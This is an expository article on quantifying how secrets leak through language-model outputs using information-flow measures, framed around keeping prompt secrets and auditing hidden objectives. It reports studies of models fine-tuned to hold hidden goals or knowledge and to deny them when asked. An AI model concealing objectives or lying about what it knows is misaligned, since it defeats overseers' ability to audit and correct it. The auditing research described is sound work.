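# Measuring how much concealed information leaks through a language model's ordinary outputs

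## Secrets, outputs and bits of information

A language model leaks information when its outputs depend on something they do not state. A company may put a password or a confidential instruction in the text that a chatbot reads before every conversation. Training may also have given a model a fact that it denies knowing, or a goal that it does not report when asked. Someone who sees only the replies may still be able to work out part of the secret, because the secret changes which replies are likely. Information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s, measures this dependence in bits. The measurement matters to people protecting a secret, who want little leakage, and to auditors looking for hidden goals, who want enough leakage to detect them.

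### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, software picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the probability of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Continuing to multiply in this way through the last word gives the probability of any complete reply.

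A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. Picking each token at random is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much the output varies. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature zero. An observer can therefore rarely be sure which reply a given secret will produce, and has to work with probabilities.

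Those probabilities depend on the prompt and the model's weights. The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it starts to answer. The user types part of it, and the developer of the application often adds a system prompt, which a University of Virginia guide defines as a hidden prompt that sets the model's rules of behaviour for the whole conversation. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Training first teaches the model to predict the next token across billions of words, then to follow instructions and match human preferences. Researchers often plant a secret by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data.

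The model draws each token from probabilities that depend on the whole prompt and on its training, including the parts of both that are irrelevant to the question. A reply can therefore depend on something it never mentions.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, tested whether a model's response to an unrelated request can reveal a secret. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even integers. They then computed how probable each list would have been under each of four PINs and under a prompt with no password. The list was most probable under the true condition 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. To check whether the model was just copying the PIN or something close to it, they discarded every list that contained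 the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number differing from it in one digit. Accuracy stayed above 73%. The scoring requires the model's weights, which an outsider using a commercial chatbot would not have.

### Disclosure and leakage

Disclosure means that the text states or implies the secret, while leakage means that the probabilities of the text depend on the secret, whether or not any sentence gives it away. The PIN experiment found leakage in lists that disclosed nothing. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) reports the same in fiction, where a secret word shaped stories that never contained it.

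Most tests of whether models keep secrets look for disclosure. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard privacy benchmarks use a judge that searches each reply for the secret, whether word for word, in paraphrase or by direct implication, and records no leak if it finds none of these. By that standard, the eight commercial models in their study leaked nothing, because all 160 direct attempts to extract a secret failed. Fairoze and colleagues nonetheless recovered secrets from several of the same models by training decoders, programs that turn outputs into guesses about the secret, on replies to harmless requests.

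The judge cannot measure leakage by reading a single reply more carefully, because leakage depends on how the replies would have differed if the secret had been different. Measuring it requires alternative secrets to compare against, and how hard those are to supply depends on the kind of secret.

### Three kinds of secret

The easiest secret to study is a value in the prompt, such as a PIN or a customer's diagnosis. A researcher can put each of the 10,000 four-digit PINs into the same prompt, keep everything else fixed, and see how the output changes.

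Leakage is harder to measure when the secret is in the model's weights, because the secret is then present in every conversation and testing a different value means training a second model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on questions whose good answers depend on whether the user is a man or a woman, and the training answers always fit the same gender. The training data never stated the user's gender, but the model learned it, used it in its advice, and denied knowing it when asked.

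An objective is a goal or preference that shapes what the model does. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, provides 56 example models, each fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained further to resist admitting it. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, turn up in many ordinary replies, while others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only in particular contexts. An objective's activation condition is the set of circumstances in which it changes the model's behaviour, and an observer who never creates those circumstances may see nothing unusual. There is also no list of possible objectives like the list of 10,000 PINs. The researchers who made the models know the 14 candidates, but an auditor facing an unfamiliar model has no such set to choose from.

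Some secrets fit more than one category. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) puts the model's hidden objective in the system prompt, with an instruction to keep it confidential. This secret acts as an objective, but it is also a value in the prompt that researchers can change as easily as a PIN. Results from such experiments therefore may not apply to objectives that come from training.

### Prior, channel and observable

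Most of the tools used below come from quantitative information flow, the study of how much computer programs leak about their secret inputs. The field's standard textbook is *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (2020), by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues.

The theory needs a prior, an observable and a channel. The prior is the set of probabilities that the observer gives to the possible secrets before seeing any output. The observable is whatever the observer sees, which for now means the text of a reply. The channel is a table with one row for each possible secret and one column for each possible observable. Each entry is the probability of that observable given that secret, so every row adds up to one. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) makes the usual assumption that the observer knows both the prior and the channel. For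 a language model, this overstates what the observer knows. Nobody can write out the probability of every possible reply, so in practice the observer has to estimate the table from samples.

As a toy example, suppose the system prompt contains one of four equally likely code words, and the reply varies only in whether it opens with "Sure" or "Of course".

| Secret | Prior | Chance of "Sure" | Chance of "Of course" | Probability after seeing "Sure" | Probability after seeing "Of course" |
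|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| green | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| blue | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| white | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The third and fourth columns are the channel, and the last two come from Bayes' rule. "Sure" has an overall probability of 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0) = 1/2. Red contributes 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 of that, so an observer who sees "Sure" should give red a probability of 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2. Green and blue contribute 1/8 each, so their probabilities stay at 1/4. White's probability falls to 0 because white never produces "Sure".

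### Counting the bits

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the observer is. For a secret S with probabilities p(s) it is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

Each of the four code words contributes 1/4 × 2, so the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, the same as for two tosses of a fair coin. After "Sure" the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. "Of course" gives the same probabilities in reverse order, so it also leaves 1.5 bits. Conditional entropy, H(S|O), is the average remaining uncertainty, weighted by how often each value of the observable O occurs. Here it is 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/2 × 1.5 = 1.5 bits.

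Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O) = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits.

The Shannon leakage of a channel under a given prior is the average amount by which the output reduces uncertainty about the secret. Lecture slides from Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) express this as "initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty". In their example, a program copies the last five bits of a random 32-bit number into public view, which leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown.

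Mutual information is symmetric, so the calculation can also start from the reply. Its two possible openings are equally likely, so the opening has 1 bit of entropy. If the observer already knew the secret, the opening would be certain for red and white and 50–50 for green and blue, which averages to 0.5 bits. The difference is again 0.5 bits, so half of the variation in the openings comes from the secret and the other half is sampling noise.

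Leakage falls quickly as the output depends less on the secret. If the chances of "Sure" were 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the channel would leak only about 0.015 bits. If all four rows were the same, it would leak nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues came close to this last case in a control that asked the model for integers between 1 and 10. The model produced nearly identical lists whatever the PIN, and identification accuracy fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

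Leakage depends on the observer's prior as well as on the channel. An observer who already knows that the code word is green or blue learns nothing from the opening, since those two rows are identical, but one who knows that it is red or white learns a full bit. A leakage figure is therefore incomplete unless it states the prior.

When all m possible secrets are equally likely, H(S) is log₂ m, and the leakage is log₂ m minus the average entropy that remains. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses this identity for text generated token by token, with leakage measured in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The identity is exact, but the average must be estimated from a finite number of sessions, so the leakage figure has sampling error.

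Shannon leakage is also an average over observables, so it can be low even if an occasional reply reveals the whole secret. Other measures, such as min-entropy leakage and g-leakage, instead score the observer's success at guessing.

### A ceiling for the keeper, a floor for the auditor

Computer security long had a simpler standard, noninterference, under which no information about one party's secret inputs may reach another. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, notes that this can be too strict. A password check violates it every time it rejects a wrong guess, because the attacker learns that the guess is not the password. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2002), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Leakage of Confidential Data*, started from that example. By their formula, one check against a random four-digit PIN leaks about 0.0015 of the PIN's 13.3 bits on average,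 which is tolerable for a login page.

Someone protecting a secret therefore wants proof that leakage cannot exceed some tolerable amount. Clark and colleagues designed their analysis to produce upper bounds of this kind for simple programs. The bound has to hold against the cleverest possible observer, and preferably under any prior, since the defender rarely knows what an attacker already suspects. For this reason, in *Capacity* (2020), a chapter of their textbook, Alvim and colleagues examine the worst leakage a defender might face.

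An auditor looking for a hidden objective needs a lower bound on leakage, to guarantee that the objective would show if it were there. An upper bound doesn't help. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches nine in ten hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 1%. If it catches only two in ten, the probability falls to about 8%, and the audit was barely worth running. Without a lower bound, the auditor cannot tell which case applies.

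In subliminal learning, a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's outputs picks up the teacher's traits even when the outputs have nothing to do with them. A trait in the weights must therefore leave some trace in unrelated text, which gives auditors some reason to hope they can detect it there. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) describes the patterns as weak and reports that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not the same one. An auditor who followed such a trace might therefore identify the wrong trait. A trace that a student picks up in training may also be invisible to an auditor who only reads the outputs.

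Experiments mostly measure how much concealed information one particular decoder can recover. If the decoder succeeds, at least that much leaked. Fairoze and colleagues note that their adversary saw only sampled text, so its success is a lower bound on what an adversary with access to the model's internals could extract. A decoder that fails may simply be a poor one, so someone keeping a secret cannot treat its failure as an upper bound on the leak. When an auditor's decoder recovers a planted objective, the result is a lower bound for that objective and little evidence about one that nobody planted.

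## Why different measures of leakage disagree

Two systems can have nearly the same Shannon leakage and still expose a secret to very different degrees. Measures based on how well an observer performs a particular task, such as guessing the secret in one try, distinguish such systems. But two of these measures can rank the systems in opposite orders if they use different tasks.

### Two programs with almost the same Shannon leakage

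In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith compared two short programs that process a secret number. Smith's argument covers numbers of many lengths, but in this example the secret is a 128-bit encryption key, with every key equally likely. The all-or-nothing program publishes the whole key if the key is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1. The low-bits program always publishes the last 17 bits of the key.

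Neither program uses randomness, so all the variation in the output comes from the key, and the Shannon leakage is the entropy of the output. The low-bits program has 2¹⁷ equally likely outputs and leaks 17 bits. The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with probability 7/8, which contributes 7/8 × log₂(8/7), or about 0.169 bits. The keys divisible by 8 make up the remaining 1/8 of the probability. Each has probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so together they contribute 1/8 × 128 = 16 bits, for a total of about 16.169 bits.

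The low-bits program is therefore slightly worse by Shannon's measure. But an observer who sees its output has only a 1/2¹¹¹ chance of guessing the other 111 bits, while the all-or-nothing program reveals the entire key one time in eight.

Shannon entropy does limit an observer's chance of guessing the secret, through Fano's inequality, which needs only the remaining entropy and the number of possible secrets. For these two programs, the limits are about 13% and 14%. The limit is close to the true chance for the all-or-nothing program (12.5%) but useless for the low-bits program. Smith notes that the inequality can't be made much stronger in general, because the all-or-nothing program nearly reaches the limit.

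Mestel traces the problem to the purpose of Shannon's theory. Someone sending many messages over a noisy line cares about the average amount that gets through. An attacker may see only one output, and a one-in-eight chance of learning the whole key is far more useful than learning 17 bits for certain.

### Scoring a single guess

Smith's alternative starts from vulnerability, the chance that an observer names the secret correctly in one try. Before any output, the best guess is the likeliest secret, so

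V(S) = maxₛ p(s).

After seeing an output, the observer picks whichever secret is now likeliest. Averaged over outputs, the chance of success is

V(S|O) = Σₒ maxₛ p(s) p(o|s).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the ratio V(S|O) / V(S). The name comes from min-entropy, −log₂ V(S), which falls by exactly this amount.

In the example with four code words, the observer starts with a 1/4 chance of guessing the word. Whichever opening appears, one word then has a probability of 1/2. This doubles the observer's chance, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, while the Shannon leakage is 0.5 bits.

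When a program has no randomness and all values of the secret are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of possible outputs. By this measure, the low-bits program still leaks 17 bits, but the all-or-nothing program leaks about 125 bits because it has 2¹²⁵ + 1 possible outputs.

A bit of min-entropy leakage always means that the attacker's chance of guessing the secret has doubled, however small it was at the start. The PIN check leaks about 0.0015 bits by Shannon's measure but a full bit by min-entropy, because the attacker's chance of naming the PIN rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Changing the measure doesn't make the login page any less safe, so reports of min-entropy leakage should include the starting chance.

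An observer with m guesses succeeds with a probability of at most m times the vulnerability, which is the probability of succeeding with one guess. If the vulnerability is tiny, an observer with a few guesses is therefore also unlikely to succeed. Lecture slides from Aarhus University describe min-entropy, which is calculated from the vulnerability, as today's consensus definition.

### Counting the guesses

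Guessing entropy is the average number of tries an observer needs when trying the secrets from likeliest to least likely. If the sorted probabilities are p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, then

G(S) = Σᵢ i pᵢ.

Finding the right code word among four equally likely ones takes an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 guesses. After either opening, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and the average falls to 1.75.

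This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, such as someone testing keys against a stolen encrypted file, but it can make a disastrous leak look small. The table adds another of Smith's examples, a high-bits program that always publishes all but the last three bits of the key.

| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Success in one guess | Success in eight guesses | Average guesses needed |
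|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 16.169 bits | 125 bits | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.3 × 10³⁸ |
| Low-bits | 17 bits | 17 bits | 1/2¹¹¹ | 1/2¹⁰⁸ | 1.3 × 10³³ |
| High-bits | 125 bits | 125 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 4.5 |

Without any output, an observer needs about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses on average. The all-or-nothing program reduces that by less than a quarter, because the seven failures in eight dominate the average. It is therefore the safest of the three by guessing entropy.

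Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences, since it gives the all-or-nothing and high-bits programs the same score. Smith points out that the high-bits program is clearly worse if the attacker gets several guesses. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because the attacker knows when the output is the real key and can choose not to guess otherwise.

### A gain function is a choice about harm

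Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst specify what counts as success. A gain function g(w, s) gives the value to the observer of making guess w when the secret is s. The guess need not be a single secret: it can be a list of candidates or a claim about some property. The observer's best expected gain before and after the output is

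V_g(S) = max_w Σₛ p(s) g(w, s)

V_g(S|O) = Σₒ max_w Σₛ p(s) p(o|s) g(w, s),

and g-leakage is log₂ of the second divided by the first. If g is 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 for anything else, g-leakage is min-entropy leakage.

Suppose a chatbot has a random four-digit PIN in its prompt and might leak information about it in one of three ways. It might state the PIN in one reply per thousand, at random, and otherwise reveal nothing. Its replies might always show whether the PIN is odd or even, or they might always show the first three digits. The middle columns of the table below give the g-leakage for an observer who wants to guess the PIN, to list ten candidates that include it, or to guess whether it is odd or even.

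| What the replies reveal | Naming the PIN | Narrowing it to ten | Odd or even | Shannon leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole PIN, once per thousand replies | 3.46 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.001 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Odd or even, always | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The first three digits, always | 9.97 bits | 9.97 bits | 0 bits | 9.97 bits |

By Shannon's measure, the chatbot that occasionally states the PIN leaks about 75 times less than the one that reveals whether it is odd or even. But it helps a thief with one try at a cash machine more, raising the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, while the odd-or-even chatbot raises it to only 2 in 10,000. The chatbot that reveals three digits badly compromises the PIN, but does no harm to someone who only minds others learning whether the PIN is odd.

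Choosing the gain function g therefore means deciding which outcomes count as harmful. If a bank card locks after three wrong attempts, the natural g equals 1 when the PIN is among the attacker's three guesses. If the secret is a diagnosis, the patient may care less about the exact condition than about whether an employer can tell that it is serious. The mathematics does not determine this choice, so two analysts who disagree about the harm will report different leakage from the same channel.

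Gains can also include penalties for wrong guesses. Suppose the observer gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for not guessing. Leakage is then the expected gain with the output minus the expected gain without it, because the gain without it is zero and a ratio would be undefined. The all-or-nothing program gives the observer an expected gain of 1/8, since the observer guesses only when the key appears, which happens one time in eight. The high-bits program gives no gain, because guessing among eight candidates loses on average and the observer does better not to guess. This measure therefore distinguishes the two programs in Smith's alarm example.

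Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) note in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* that the older measures (min-entropy, Shannon entropy and guessing entropy) are all instances of the same scheme. For Shannon entropy, the "guess" is a complete set of probabilities, and the observer's penalty is −log₂ of the probability placed on the true secret. The lowest achievable average penalty is H(S). Shannon leakage therefore measures how much the output helps someone who must report their honest probabilities. This task does arise in practice, but rarely for someone trying to steal a secret.

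### When nobody knows what the observer wants

A defender often can't specify g because they don't know what the attacker wants to learn, which may not be the secret itself. For example, someone who learns a patient's diagnosis may want to know whether the patient will soon stop working, which depends only loosely on the diagnosis.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define maximal leakage to cover all such cases. Let U be anything that depends on the secret, possibly with some randomness of its own, and that the output can reveal only through the secret. For each U, compare the chance of guessing it with and without the output. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest ratio over every possible U. This looks impossible to compute, since there are infinitely many candidates for U, but Issa and colleagues prove that it equals

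log₂ Σₒ maxₛ p(o|s).

To calculate maximal leakage, we add up each output's highest probability under any possible secret and take the base-2 logarithm of the sum. In the code-word example, the highest probability is 1 for both "Sure" (when the secret is red) and "Of course" (when it is white). The sum is 2, so the maximal leakage is 1 bit. If every secret gave the same output probabilities, the sum would be 1 and the leakage 0.

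The formula depends on the prior only through which secrets are possible, so a defender doesn't need to know what the attacker already suspects. If maximal leakage is ℓ bits, seeing the output multiplies anyone's chance of guessing anything about the secret by at most 2^ℓ. Issa and colleagues also show that the chance rises by at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ), which is about 7 percentage points when maximal leakage is 0.1 bits.

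They then show that the formula stays the same if the observer may choose what to guess after seeing the output, make several guesses, count a near miss as a success, or maximise any gain function. When every secret has a nonzero probability, the measure also equals min-capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage under any prior. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) places the measure within a broader family, in which the gain depends on the probability of guessing correctly.

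Maximal leakage is never smaller than Shannon leakage and can be larger by any factor, so a low Shannon leakage doesn't guarantee a low maximal leakage. In the weaker version of the code-word channel, where the chances of "Sure" were 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, Shannon leakage was about 0.015 bits, while maximal leakage was log₂(0.6 + 0.6), or about 0.26 bits.

### Converting accuracy into bits

Experiments on language models usually report how often a decoder was right. Converting that accuracy into bits requires choosing a measure, and the choice greatly affects the number of bits.

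Take two equally likely secrets and an observer who picks the right one 78% of the time. The chance of success has risen from 0.5 to 0.78, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.78 / 0.5) = 0.64 bits. For Shannon leakage, suppose the errors are symmetric, meaning that the observer mistakes each secret for the other equally often. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.78 log₂ 0.78 − 0.22 log₂ 0.22 = 0.76 bits,

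which leaves a leakage of 0.24 bits. In guesses, the average falls from 1.5 to 1.22.

| Accuracy with two equally likely secrets | Shannon leakage, symmetric errors | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 0.029 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 78% | 0.24 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The measures agree when the observer does no better than chance or is always right, and the ratio between them is largest for weak leaks. At 51% accuracy, the min-entropy figure is about 100 times the Shannon figure. A reader who sees "0.03 bits" without the name of the measure can't tell whether the observer was right 51% or 60% of the time.

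Accuracy alone doesn't determine Shannon leakage either. An observer who knows the answer for certain 56% of the time, and guesses at random otherwise, is also right 78% of the time. The Shannon leakage is then 0.56 bits, more than double the symmetric figure, while the min-entropy leakage is still 0.64 bits. A decoder that reports its confidence lets the experimenter tell these cases apart.

When there are two equally likely secrets, an observer's accuracy of 22% indicates as much leakage as an accuracy of 78%, because the observer can reverse every guess. Accuracy this low could occur if a model told to protect a secret word avoided it so much that it mentioned the alternative more often. An observer who took each mention as a hint would do worse than chance until they noticed the pattern. Accuracy that stays below 50% over many trials is therefore evidence of a leak.

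The same conversion works with more candidates. In the PIN experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, accuracy was 77.2% with five conditions. If the five were equally likely, the min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.772 / 0.2), or about 1.95 bits. By Fano's inequality, the same accuracy implies a Shannon leakage of at least about 1.1 of a possible 2.3 bits. Both figures are for a choice among five conditions, so they don't measure how many bits of a PIN the lists would reveal to someone choosing among all 10,000.

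### Observers who start with a false belief

All the calculations so far assume that the observer's prior is correct. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider object that real attackers act on beliefs that may be wrong, and that measuring uncertainty gives absurd results when they are.

In their example, a password is A, B or C. Because of an informant, the attacker gives A a probability of 98% and B and C 1% each. The attacker tries A, and the system rejects it because the password is C. The attacker now gives B and C 50% each. Entropy has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit. Leakage is usually calculated by subtracting the new entropy from the old, which here gives −0.84 bits, even though the attacker has learned that the password is not A.

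Clarkson and colleagues measure accuracy instead. If b is the attacker's belief before the output, b′ the belief after it, and s* the true secret, the information flow is

log₂ [b′(s*) / b(s*)].

In the example, the login attempt conveys log₂(0.5 / 0.01), or 5.64 bits. Had the password been A, the successful login would have conveyed only log₂(1 / 0.98), or 0.03 bits, because it would have confirmed what the attacker already thought. The 5.64 bits exceed the 1.6 bits needed to store one of three passwords because, as Clarkson and colleagues explain, the attacker's belief was so wrong that correcting it took a lot of information.

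The accuracy measure can also be negative. Suppose a program copies a secret bit to the screen but flips it 1% of the time, and the attacker initially considers both values equally likely. When a flip occurs, the attacker becomes 99% sure of the wrong value. Entropy falls by 0.92 bits, which looks like a leak, but the accuracy measure gives a flow of −5.64 bits because the program has misinformed the attacker. The same can happen to someone reading a chatbot's replies, since sampling occasionally produces a reply more typical of a different secret.

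If the attacker's belief is correct, averaging this flow over all secrets and outputs gives ordinary Shannon leakage. The average therefore has the same problem as Shannon leakage on the all-or-nothing program, as Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi (2010) point out in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*. To fix this, they combine the two ideas. The observer guesses the secret that the belief makes most likely, and the score is the true probability that this guess is right.

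In one of their examples, a program shows only whether a secret number from 0 to 3 is in the lower or upper half of that range. If the number is 3 and an observer is wrongly convinced that it is even, seeing "upper half" will make the observer certain that it is 2. The output has ruled out half of the possibilities, but it hasn't helped the observer at all and can't correct the mistake.

### Choosing a measure for each kind of secret

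*An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) starts from the premise that no single measure suits every situation. For secrets in language models, the choice of measure depends mainly on how many values the secret could have and how likely each one is.

Min-entropy leakage, or the version that allows as many guesses as the login page does, suits a password or PIN in a prompt because the harm comes from someone guessing the exact value. For richer information, such as a medical record or a confidential instruction, the defender can't foresee which detail will matter, so maximal leakage is the safer basis for a guarantee about how much leaks.

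A fact learned in training often has only a few plausible values. In the experiment by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, the fact was the user's gender, which had two possible values, so the conversion table above applies directly if the observer starts at even odds. If the observer instead starts from a stereotype, the table no longer applies directly, and the accuracy-based measure shows whether the model's advice corrected or reinforced that belief.

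Min-entropy leakage is a poor measure for hidden objectives. Suppose again that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an audit flags 80% of those models and 10% of the others. A flag raises the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 47%. But "no hidden objective" is still the best single guess whether or not the model is flagged, so the chance of guessing correctly stays at 90% and the min-entropy leakage is zero. Shannon leakage, however, is 0.16 bits, and g-leakage is 0.69 bits if catching a hidden objective is worth ten times as much as correctly clearing a harmless model.

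G-leakage with explicit stakes is therefore the natural measure for an auditor. Maximal leakage is higher still in this example, at 0.77 bits, but it is an upper bound on what anyone could gain. A high value guarantees that some question about the model has become easier to answer, though not necessarily the auditor's.

Whichever gain function an auditor chooses, they still need a list of possible objectives. An auditor who gives the true objective a prior probability of zero will never raise it, whatever the model writes, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. Clarkson and colleagues avoid this by requiring every possible secret to start with at least some minimum probability. An auditor can imitate that by adding "some other objective" to the list, but the channel then needs a row for that entry, and nobody knows how often a model with an unspecified objective would give each reply.

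## The most a channel can leak, and how leakage adds up over many questions

Capacity is the largest leakage a channel allows under any prior, so it gives a defender a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the observer already suspects. It also limits how much an observer can learn from a long series of replies, which sets a minimum number of questions that any attacker or auditor would need.

### Two kinds of capacity

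A channel's Shannon capacity is its largest Shannon leakage over all priors. The weaker version of the code-word channel, where the chance of "Sure" is 0.6 for red, 0.5 for green or blue, and 0.4 for white, leaks about 0.015 bits when all four words are equally likely. It leaks most to an observer who has already ruled out green and blue and considers red and white equally likely. That observer gains 0.029 bits, which is the channel's Shannon capacity.

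Min-capacity, the same maximum for min-entropy leakage, is easier to calculate, because the prior that makes all secrets equally likely always reaches it. With m equally likely secrets, the observer's chance of guessing correctly is 1/m before the output and (1/m) Σₒ maxₛ p(o|s) after it. Dividing the second by the first gives

min-capacity = log₂ Σₒ maxₛ p(o|s),

the same formula as for maximal leakage, which gave 0.26 bits for the weaker code-word channel. The sum adds up the largest entry in each column of the channel's table.

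Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues note in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that min-capacity is never smaller than Shannon capacity. When the channel has no randomness, both equal log₂ of the number of possible outputs. Smith's program, which publishes a 128-bit key only if the key is divisible by 8, leaked about 16 bits by Shannon's measure and 125 by min-entropy. Both of its capacities are 125 bits, because an attacker might already know that the key is divisible by 8, in which case the program always publishes it.

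### The miracle theorem

Min-capacity limits much more than the chance of guessing a secret exactly. Alvim and colleagues proved, in the 2012 paper that introduced g-leakage, that no prior and no gain function can make g-leakage larger than min-capacity, provided that the gains are never negative. Researchers call this the miracle theorem, but the proof takes only a few lines. It starts from the formula for the observer's best expected gain after seeing the output:

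V_g(S|O) = Σₒ max_w Σₛ p(s) p(o|s) g(w, s).

Replace each p(o|s) with the largest entry in its column. Because the gains are never negative, this can only increase the total. The column's largest entry no longer depends on s, so it can move outside the inner sum, and what remains inside is V_g(S), the best expected gain without any output. Therefore

V_g(S|O) ≤ V_g(S) × Σₒ maxₛ p(o|s),

and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

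The theorem fails if gains can be negative. Suppose an observer must choose between two secrets with probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, and gains 1 for a correct guess but loses 1 for a wrong one. Without any output, the expected gain is at best 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. A reply that reveals the secret raises it to 1. This hundredfold increase is 6.6 bits of g-leakage, although the channel's min-capacity is 1 bit.

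Min-capacity equals maximal leakage, so it also bounds the leakage about related secrets that the defender has never considered. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) describes a user who must change a password of A, B or C to a different one of those letters. An onlooker then glimpses one of the two letters that are not the new password. If the user still has the old password on another account, the glimpse leaks information about that account too. The glimpsed letter is the old password half the time, while a blind guess would be right a third of the time, so the leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. This equals the min-capacity of the glimpse as a channel for the new password, so a defender who calculated that capacity would have bounded the leakage about the other account without knowing that the account existed.

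As with the login page's PIN check, a ratio alone doesn't show how serious a leak is. Alvim and colleagues imagine a database of 1,000 random 10-bit passwords that reveals one randomly chosen user's password. The leakage is 10 bits whether an observer wants the whole database or any one password. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless, but the chance of guessing any one password rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

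### Limiting what the model can write

The simplest way to guarantee low leakage is to restrict the possible replies. If the observer sees only "yes" or "no", the channel matrix has two columns. No entry can exceed 1, so the column maxima add up to at most 2 and the min-capacity is at most 1 bit. This limit holds even if the replies are chosen to reveal the secret. Allowing a refusal as a third reply raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the observer can also time the reply, each combination of reply and time needs its own column, and the limit rises again.

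For free text, the same argument gives a limit too high to be useful. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so a reply of 300 tokens can carry up to about 5,000 bits. A four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, so a single token can carry all of it.

Limiting replies to yes or no doesn't protect a four-digit PIN for long if the observer can keep asking. Each question like "Is it above 4999?" can halve the remaining range, so 14 truthful answers are enough to identify the PIN. The defender therefore has to limit the number of replies as well as their form.

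### Making replies nearly independent of the secret

Free text can also have a low capacity if every reply is almost equally likely under every secret. Suppose no reply is more than e^ε times as likely under one secret as under any other, where ε is a small positive number. For any secret s₀, the largest entry in each column is then at most e^ε times the entry for s₀. The entries for s₀ add up to 1, so the column maxima add up to at most e^ε. Min-capacity is therefore at most log₂ e^ε, or about 1.44ε bits.

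Differential privacy, a standard method for protecting people whose data are in a database, imposes a similar condition. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) describes it as adding a controlled amount of noise so that no individual's data significantly changes the results. The condition usually applies to databases that differ in one person's record, but the bound above needs it to hold for every pair of secrets.

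Ordinary language models don't guarantee this. A reply that states the PIN may be thousands of times more likely when that PIN is in the prompt. A developer would have to enforce the condition by changing the model's token probabilities. The smaller ε is, the less any reply can depend on the confidential part of the prompt, even when the user has a good reason to want it to.

### Adding up the replies

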